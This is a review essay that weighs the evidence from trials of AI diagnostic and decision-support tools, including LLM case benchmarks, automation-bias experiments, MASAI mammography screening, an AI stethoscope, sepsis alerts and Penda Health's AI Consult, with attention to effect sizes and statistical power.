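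In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a reply to the paper, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and the doctors cannot be clearly attributed to better reasoning. The objection is fair, because scoring that never penalises wrong answers favours whoever lists the most options. The trial's designers had capped the points for each question to limit this effect. GPT-4 scored less than half as much as o1-preview under the same rules, so o1-preview's advantage cannot come only from the scoring.

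Brodeur and colleagues also ran a test on real, unedited records from 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. They asked the full version of o1 and two senior doctors for likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists and could almost never tell whether a person or a machine had written them. The table gives the share of patients whose list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

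| | On arrival | After the emergency doctor's assessment | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67% | 72% | 82% |
| First doctor | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Second doctor | 50% | 53% | 70% |

The model's advantage was greatest on arrival, when the record held the least information. If the model only repeated what clinicians had written down, one would expect the opposite. However, both doctors worked from the text and never saw the patients. In the sepsis study by Knack and colleagues, doctors at the bedside did better than the model. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that a more accurate list of diagnoses may not change those decisions. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors at naming the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

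### How much of the advice was new

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded how often the AI was right about a case that the physician had got wrong, which an average score does not show. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physician saw the answer chosen by an AI assistant called CORA and the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

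From the published counts, the 736 decisions can be sorted by who was right at first:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 |

In 473 decisions, or 64%, CORA told physicians what they already knew. In 171, or 23%, it gave them a correct answer that they lacked, and they adopted it 110 times. In 48, only the physician was right, and physicians gave up their correct answer 17 times. The effect of advice on accuracy therefore depends on four quantities:

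gain = (share of cases where only the AI is right × how often clinicians switch to it) − (share where only the clinician is right × how often clinicians give way)

The calculated gain is 0.232 × 0.643 − 0.065 × 0.354, or 12.6 percentage points. The measured gain was 11.8 points because physicians also abandoned six correct answers that CORA had confirmed.

If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If they had always known whether to trust CORA or themselves, they would have reached 94%. They scored 5 points below the first figure and 11 below the second because of how they judged CORA's advice, which all of them had on the screen.

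The experiment probably slightly overstates how much the advice helped. Every physician answered alone first and then looked again with CORA. No group looked again without it, even though some people correct their own mistakes on a second look. The physicians also had to rate each citation, so they probably read the advice more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

### Why the pair falls short of the model

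Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A model that outscores clinicians on the same cases must be giving some correct answers that they don't have, so GPT-4 could offer the doctors more than they already knew. Much of that information did not make it into their answers.

Several things could explain why doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 and gave it the whole case. The doctors wrote their own questions with no training, so some may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. Others may have seen them and stuck to their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, stresses that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have widened the gap. A doctor short of time may know three findings that count against a diagnosis but write down only one,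 and so lose points without lacking any information.

Other experiments are inconclusive, and those that Jackson and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a pooled analysis in which clinicians helped by language models did better on average than clinicians alone. The size of the gain varied with the model and the type of case, and the analysis found a substantial risk that studies without a gain had gone unpublished.

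### Clinician first or AI first

If doctors gained little from GPT-4 because they did not know how to prompt it, a system with the prompts built in should help them more. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built such a system by giving GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions. The clinician pasted in the case, and the system produced its own diagnoses and next steps. It then marked where these agreed or disagreed with the clinician's and gave a critique of each diagnosis. The trial had 70 doctors and used the same six cases and scoring as the first Goh trial. One group saw the AI's output before answering. The other group answered alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers.

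| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups came close to the AI's own score. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the system, since GPT-4 alone had done about as well in the earlier trial. This is plausible, but their doctors also had more practice with such tools, with about 39% using generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it could not separate the two explanations.

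Whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own made no clear difference to the overall score, though the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the parts that matter most for care, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. But clinicians who read the AI's opinion first may anchor on it, meaning they find it hard to think of anything else. When the clinician went first, the AI anchored on the clinician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. Hospitals could keep the AI's opinion independent by having the model finish its assessment before anyone enters the clinician's view.

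When doctors revised their answers after reading the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Yet about 97% of the doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied it with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, using a description and a chest X-ray. They saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia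 to anyone aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw a coloured map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model, a kind of explanation that regulators hope will help clinicians spot faulty models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's maps clearly highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Healthcare Dive reports that the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, a difference that could be due to chance.

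Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and others recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to check a model's output. Each doctor judged six cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

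Misleading AI explanations can make beginners much less accurate. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Students with no help answered 21% correctly, those given correct AI-written explanations 23%, and those given plausible but misleading ones 9%. According to Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial, 70% of the misled group's wrong answers were the one the misleading explanation promoted, against 25% in the group without help. That is nearly two-thirds of all answers in the misled group and about a fifth in the group without help. Students given either kind of explanation were more confident than those given none.

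These figures shouldn't be applied to doctors, because the students lacked the knowledge to resist wrong advice. Without help, they did no better than guessing, which would score 20% to 25% because questions of this kind usually offer four or five options. An experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that persuasive explanations of wrong advice reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Among 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced training was linked to far lower odds of automation bias, although the sample is very small. But experience does not always protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right, and only 20% to 46% of the time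 when it was wrong.

The dermatology experiment suggests that wrong advice gets past specialists when its citations seem to support it. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that one did. The difference is very large, though the numbers are small. Physicians also adopted correct advice more often when it seemed well supported (77%) than when it did not (34%). Citations that seem supportive therefore make doctors more willing to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, and the net effect depends on how often it is wrong. At the overall rates at which physicians followed correct and wrong advice in this experiment, advice would start to do net harm once cases in which only the physician was right outnumbered those in which only the AI was right by about 1.8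 to one.

Researchers have begun to test warnings about AI errors. A general disclaimer does not seem to help. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found that one did not change how medical students made diagnoses. A warning about the particular case may do better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a much newer model than those in the earlier trials, to 72 doctors trained to use AI. They again planted serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval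 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but planted errors are probably the easiest kind to catch this way, because the three rating models were unlikely to share a mistake that a researcher had inserted. When a language model makes its own mistake, on a rare disease or a misleading record, other models may make the same one and give it a green light.

### What written cases leave out

These experiments used difficult cases by design. Goh and colleagues excluded very rare diseases and simple cases with few plausible diagnoses. Difficult cases give the AI more room to improve diagnoses than it would have in ordinary practice. If a doctor is right about 95 of 100 patients, even a perfect model can help correct only five diagnoses, and if doctors accept its advice as often as the dermatologists did, they will correct about three. Some of those three patients would have received the same treatment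 anyway.

The participants were also unusually attentive, since they had volunteered, had no other work during the hour and, in the US trials, were paid. In the first Goh trial, every doctor with access to GPT-4 whose transcript survived had used it. On a ward, a clinician may not open the advice at all, so researchers in live care also measure whether clinicians act on it, as in a trial in sixteen Kenyan clinics. Because no real patient was at risk, doctors judging written cases may have accepted doubtful suggestions more easily, or taken less trouble to look into good ones.

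The error rate is artificial too. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong can measure automation bias with few participants, but it cannot show how much harm a tool would do if it erred once in 20 or 50 cases. Rare errors could do less harm in total, but they could also be harder to notice, because a clinician who has found the tool right 30 times in a row has little reason to check it the next time.

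Most important, someone has already collected the relevant facts in a written case, as the nurses did for the Kenyan scenarios. In a real consultation, the doctor has to decide what to ask, and may never learn the fact that would lead the model to the right answer. Everett and colleagues add that language models were probably trained on many texts laid out like written cases, which may also give them an advantage. The Boston emergency records partly avoid these problems because they were raw, but clinicians had still chosen what to write in them.

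A few researchers have tested AI help in conditions closer to practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, physicians talked with simulated patients while an AI listened and made suggestions. The physicians therefore got advice while they were still gathering information and forming their first ideas. Even with this design, the researchers saw signs that physicians relied on the AI too much.

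## Trials in live care that measured detection and clinicians' actions

In live care, clinicians have other patients waiting and can ignore the software. Most trials in this setting have measured process outcomes, such as cancers found or antibiotics given on time. AI has done best at reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?* puts breast screening and colonoscopy first among the uses with evidence of benefit, and researchers have run randomised trials of AI in both.

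### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read a woman's images and helped them look for cancers.

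Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and false positives did not rise significantly.

Those figures describe what radiologists found, so they are process outcomes. The trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was closer to a health outcome. Interval cancers are those that screening does not find and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

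| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, the interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large fall, no change or a modest rise. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% rise, is just inside it. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported the 12% reduction as an established fact. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80%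 chance of confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and MASAI had about 53,000 in each.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The published figures match a definition of sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%). Finding more cancers at screening raises this share even if just as many women develop interval cancers. With 6.4 found at screening and the interval rate unchanged at 1.76, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain would have appeared even if no interval cancers had been avoided.

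The best-established benefit of the software in MASAI is that it saved radiologists time. A screening service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it for that reason, since women did no worse on the outcomes the trial measured.

Two large non-randomised studies also had favourable results. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04). In AI-STREAM, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 in Korea's screening programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined ratio for MASAI and these two studies but advises against using it, because the three addressed different questions.

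### What happens to the extra cancers

In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Interval cancers, those diagnosed in the two years after screening, fell by 0.21 per 1,000, or about one for every seven extra cancers found. The other six would have been found later or not at all.

Every cancer found counts equally in a detection rate, but whether a woman benefits from an early diagnosis depends on the kind of cancer she has. If it would have spread before the next screening, finding it now may save her life. If it grows slowly, doctors might have cured it just as well two years later, and she only learns of it sooner. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms in her lifetime. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and treating them does only harm.

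The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra cancers reflect real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to matter than those still confined to the milk ducts. But small cancers that have not spread are also the ones doctors can most often still cure if they are found at the next screening instead. Counting cancers in later rounds would help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If the AI group has fewer cancers next time, the software was finding them early, but if its total stays higher for many years, some of them were probably overdiagnosed. Showing an effect on deaths would take even longer and need far more women.

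### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and marks suspicious spots on the screen. Trials usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, included six randomised trials of AI for colonoscopy among 17 trials of AI that reads images and signals. They found consistent gains in diagnostic accuracy across the 17 trials. They did not calculate an average effect for colonoscopy because the trials differed in their software, the doctors' experience, bowel preparation and the patients they accepted.

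Removing an adenoma can prevent a cancer, so adenoma detection is more closely linked to health than many other process outcomes. But the adenomas that are easiest to miss are small, and most small adenomas never become cancerous. In an invented example, software raises the number of people in whom doctors find an adenoma from 350 to 420 per 1,000. Of the 70 extra people, 60 have only tiny adenomas, which would lead to cancer in one person in 300, and 10 have larger ones, which would lead to cancer in one in 20. Removing all of these adenomas would prevent 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 cancers. If all 70 people had only tiny adenomas, the detection rate would be the same, but removing them would prevent only 0.23 cancers.

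The drawbacks are a small risk of bleeding when a doctor removes a growth and earlier repeat colonoscopies for some of these 70 people. Non-randomised studies have also raised the concern that doctors who get used to the software find fewer adenomas when they work without it.

### An AI stethoscope in British general practice

AI has plenty of room to improve the diagnosis of heart failure, in which the heart does not pump blood properly. In more than 70% of British cases, doctors diagnose it only after an emergency admission, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Half of those patients had already had symptoms or seen someone in primary care. A tool that identified them would give their doctors new information.

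The device in this trial, about the size of a playing card, records 15 seconds of heart sounds and an ECG. Three algorithms then check for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and valve disease. If the device flags heart failure, the patient has a blood test and a heart scan.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 205 practices. Staff at 96 practices, with 701,933 registered patients, received the stethoscopes and training. The other 109, with 851,242 patients, continued usual care. After 12 months, the researchers compared new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, including those nobody had examined with the device. This intention-to-treat analysis kept the groups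 as they were randomly assigned. The diagnosis rate in the practices with stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The practices with stethoscopes also did not have more patients diagnosed in the community instead of in hospital.

Clinicians rarely used the stethoscopes. Over a year, 972 of them carried out 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, on at most 1.8% of the registered patients. Pillay, in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, reports that nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month, and that five practices made 34% of all recordings. Clinicians had to type the results into the patient's record themselves, and they ranked a connection to the record system above payment as something that would get them to use the device more. The TRICORDER protocol left use of the device to their discretion, so the trial tested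 the effect of making it available, which is also what a health service would do if it bought the stethoscopes.

### How much low use explains

Patients whom clinicians examined with the AI stethoscope were diagnosed with heart failure 2.33 times as often as similar patients at the other practices, with atrial fibrillation 3.45 times as often, and with valve disease 1.92 times as often. The team presented these figures at a conference in August 2025, and newspapers reported them as a success. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an article for Imperial College London, where the trial's leaders work, Medcalf attributes the flat overall result mainly to doctors not using the device consistently.

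Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, is more cautious in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). He points out that the higher figures are no longer randomised evidence, because they depend on how well the researchers matched patients. They also cover only about half of those examined, since the team could not link the rest to their records. According to a passage from the paper quoted in a reader's comment on the post, examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Doctors probably also used the device more when they were already worried about a patient's heart, and would have ordered a scan even without the algorithm. Matching on recorded illnesses cannot fully remove that difference. The comparison may therefore attribute to the stethoscope an effect of the doctor's own suspicion, much as the first Epic sepsis model's apparent performance reflected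 clinicians' orders.

A rough calculation shows whether the two results fit together. The expected rise in diagnoses across a whole practice is

rise = share of patients examined × their risk compared with the average patient × (rate ratio − 1)

If the examined patients had only average risk, a true ratio of 2.33 would raise the total by 0.018 × 1 × 1.33, or 2.4%, just above the trial's upper limit of 2%. But the device was meant for people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs. If their risk was five times the average, the same ratio would raise the total by 12%, which the trial all but rules out. At that higher risk, a ratio of 1.28, the lower limit of the estimate for heart failure, would raise the total by about 2.5%.

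Because the device was little used, the trial could not have detected a modest effect, but low use does not justify the claim that the device doubles detection. More use would also produce more false alarms, because two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure did not have it. Pillay contrasts the trial with EAGLE, an American trial in which doctors received a warning through the patient's record along with the ECG report, and detection rose. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of AI-read ECGs on heart failure detection across the trials it pooled.

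### Reminders to finish sepsis care

Some tools aim to help clinicians complete treatment for patients they already suspect are ill. A trial at a large referral hospital, which ran from December 2020 to November 2021, tested reminders to complete the sepsis care that guidelines recommend within three hours, such as blood cultures and antibiotics. When a patient met set criteria, software asked the clinician whether sepsis was likely. If the clinician agreed, the patient joined the trial and the software tracked which steps were missing. In alternating weeks, it either paged the clinician when less than an hour remained before a deadline or sent no page.

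Of the 3,269 patients who joined, 1,377 still had steps missing as a deadline approached.

| | Reminder weeks | Silent weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 670 | 707 |
| All steps ordered on time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| All steps delivered on time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Antibiotics stopped within 48 hours | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| Deaths | 8.4% | 8.3% |

The reminders changed what clinicians did, with a difference in care delivered of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.8). Without the silent weeks for comparison, the effect would be easy to overestimate. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes the uncontrolled rollout of a similar platform, in which clinicians did what was asked after 38% of pages. Some of them would have done it anyway, as clinicians in the silent weeks did for about a fifth of their patients.

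The death rates were almost identical, but the trial was far too small to show whether the reminders save lives. With about 700 patients in each group, the true difference in death rates could be about three percentage points in either direction. Any real effect must be much smaller, because only 5.6 more patients in every 100 received complete care. If complete care cut the risk of death by a quarter, from 8.4% to 6.3%, the reminders would prevent about 0.12 deaths per 100 patients (0.056 × 2.1), or one for every 850. A trial would need about 860,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

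Some of the patients also probably never had a bacterial infection, so finishing their sepsis care on time could not have saved them. Clinicians had judged sepsis likely in all the patients, but they stopped antibiotics within 48 hours in about a third, and cultures from more than two-thirds grew nothing.

### Feedback from a language model

Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, tried to improve sepsis care through feedback on patients who had already left. This is not decision support in the usual sense, because the feedback comes too late to help the patient it describes. US hospitals report how often they comply with SEP-1, Medicare's 63-step measure of sepsis care. The University of California, San Diego, had to report only 20 cases a month, about four months after discharge, so emergency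 doctors seldom heard how well they had complied.

The researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge from every eligible patient's record at discharge whether the care had met the measure. They ran the model three times on each case and took the majority answer. Three experienced reviewers then checked every case and agreed with the model in 92%. Doctors in the feedback group received an email that either congratulated them or summarised what had gone wrong and how to correct it, and sometimes a call from the head of the sepsis programme. Doctors in the control group heard only about the cases the hospital reported to Medicare, usually three or four months later.

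The team randomly assigned 66 doctors, who treated 301 eligible patients, to a feedback group or a control group. Care met the measure for 82.9% of patients in the feedback group and 70.1% in the control group. The estimated gain was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4).

Much of this gain may have come from better record-keeping. The largest difference was in a step that calls for 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which doctors failed for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the control group. But a doctor can also pass this step by recording a good reason for giving less, such as heart failure. More patients in the feedback group did receive the full amount, though the difference could be due to chance. Boussina and colleagues accept that better records may explain part of the result. Clinical Trials Arena identifies the tool's maker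 as Clariyon, whose chief medical officer, Mike McCurdy, is a co-author of the paper. He said that the platform "actively drives proactive clinical interventions", a stronger claim than the paper makes.

One physician who rated the trial by Boussina and colleagues for the literature service KT+ noted that the feedback group had 180 patients and the control group 121, and suspected that doctors who knew their group had influenced which patients counted. Most of the difference is explained by the number of doctors in each group. After some doctors left or saw no eligible patients, 30 remained in the feedback group and 23 in the control group, with an average of 6.0 and 5.3 patients each. However, seven control doctors had no eligible patients, compared with two in the feedback group, so the rater's concern isn't fully resolved.

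Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly. The researchers had planned for 300 patients, enough to detect a 15-point rise in compliance. If 15% of such patients die, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a fall to about 5%. Even if complete care saved every patient who would otherwise have died, 13 more compliant cases per 100 patients would prevent only about two deaths. The link between SEP-1 and survival is also doubtful, since a systematic review cited by Boussina and colleagues found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that compliance saves lives.

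### A tool that doctors opened less and less

An emergency department spent four weeks testing SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* and summarised in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

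Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open it dropped by 28% with every hour worked. A doctor with a 67% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 35% chance after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the fall in use to fatigue. Tired doctors may well skip an optional screen, but fatigue within a shift cannot easily explain the fall over four weeks, since doctors come back rested. They may have learned which suggestions added nothing to what they knew. This would fit with the odds of opening the tool being about three times as high for radiology consultations, where they may have had more to learn. The department may also have been more crowded late in a shift. Interviews with the doctors, or a record of what they planned before opening the tool, could help separate these causes.

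### Where each tool's benefit stopped

The tools in these trials failed at different links between an output and a benefit, or researchers stopped measuring at different ones.

| Tool | Links with good evidence | Weak or untested link |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography AI (MASAI) | Radiologists found cancers they would have missed | Helping the patient: the fall in interval cancers could be chance |
| Colonoscopy software | Doctors found more adenomas | Helping the patient: trials counted adenomas, not cancers |
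| AI stethoscope | Some flags were correct, though two-thirds for heart failure were false | Being noticed: clinicians rarely used it |
| Sepsis reminders | Clinicians finished more care on time | Helping the patient: the trial was too small |
| Sepsis feedback | Compliance with the measure rose | Changing care: part of the gain may be better records |
| Emergency department assistant | Its advice was nearly always appropriate | Being noticed, and perhaps being new: use more than halved |

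Radiologists used the mammography software as part of a task they had to do anyway, whereas doctors had to remember to pick up the stethoscope or open the emergency department assistant. That difference probably explains much of the gap in use. But delivering advice automatically does not ensure that clinicians act on it. The sepsis pages reached clinicians who had already said that sepsis was likely, and 77% of their patients still did not receive complete care on time.

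## A language model in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Since February 2024, its clinicians have had access to AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model to comment on their notes. Researchers have reviewed the tool's advice, compared the notes of clinicians with and without it, and run a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the trial was one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patients' health.

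Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Officers treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask. If AI mostly repeats what skilled clinicians already know, it should help more here than in a hospital full of specialists. On the written Kenyan cases described earlier, language models scored higher than doctors.

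### From a button to a traffic light

The first version of AI Consult was a button in the electronic record that clinicians pressed when they wanted advice, choosing what kind of comment to get. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mostly pressed the button for difficult cases and tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, so the tool could rarely catch a mistake they had no reason to suspect.

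Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to check every visit automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to the next, the record system sends the note so far to GPT-4o. Standing instructions describe the clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

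Green shows a tick on the screen. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can leave the note unchanged. If the officer changes the note, the model checks it again.

Penda settled the details by trial and error. It first considered checking the note only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rules on incomplete histories because they set off too many red alerts, though missing vital signs still triggered one.

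Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the tool helped one officer, Vyonne Njeri. She saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

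### Advice that left most notes unchanged

To see how often that happens, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of trained doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The review covered only visits that involved the push-button version and its longest type of comment, which made up about 15% of uses. The doctors compared the officer's first note, the model's advice and the final note.

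The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases and contained invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. Some errors came from local abbreviations, as when the model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. In 94% of cases, the doctors thought the advice offered a new diagnostic insight. But in 917 visits (62%), officers made no changes in response.

The first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits. The advice led officers to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). In 362 visits, officers continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

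The model also gave harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final note. The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice, but the two percentages are not a fair comparison. In many of the 37 most serious cases, which the researchers rechecked, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who left the note unchanged would appear to have followed this kind of harmful advice, but to have ignored a correction. Part of the gap may therefore reflect officers' tendency to leave their notes alone. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

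"New" is also an uncertain label, because the reviewers could see what an officer had written but not what the officer knew. A long comment on a short note will nearly always contain something the note does not. Still, if the officers already knew what the advice said, it is hard to explain the 362 visits in which a risky plan went ahead despite helpful advice.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the traffic-light version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. Then 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

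| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that graders found a treatment error in about 57% of notes without AI and 49% with it. So the tool helped, but about half of the notes written with it still had a serious flaw in the treatment plan.

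The benefit depended on persuading officers to use the advice. In the first month, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was about the same in both groups, at 35% to 40%. The model also ran in the comparison group but its alerts were hidden from officers, which let researchers count them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached officers and showed them how their own rate compared with their colleagues'. The share then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards.

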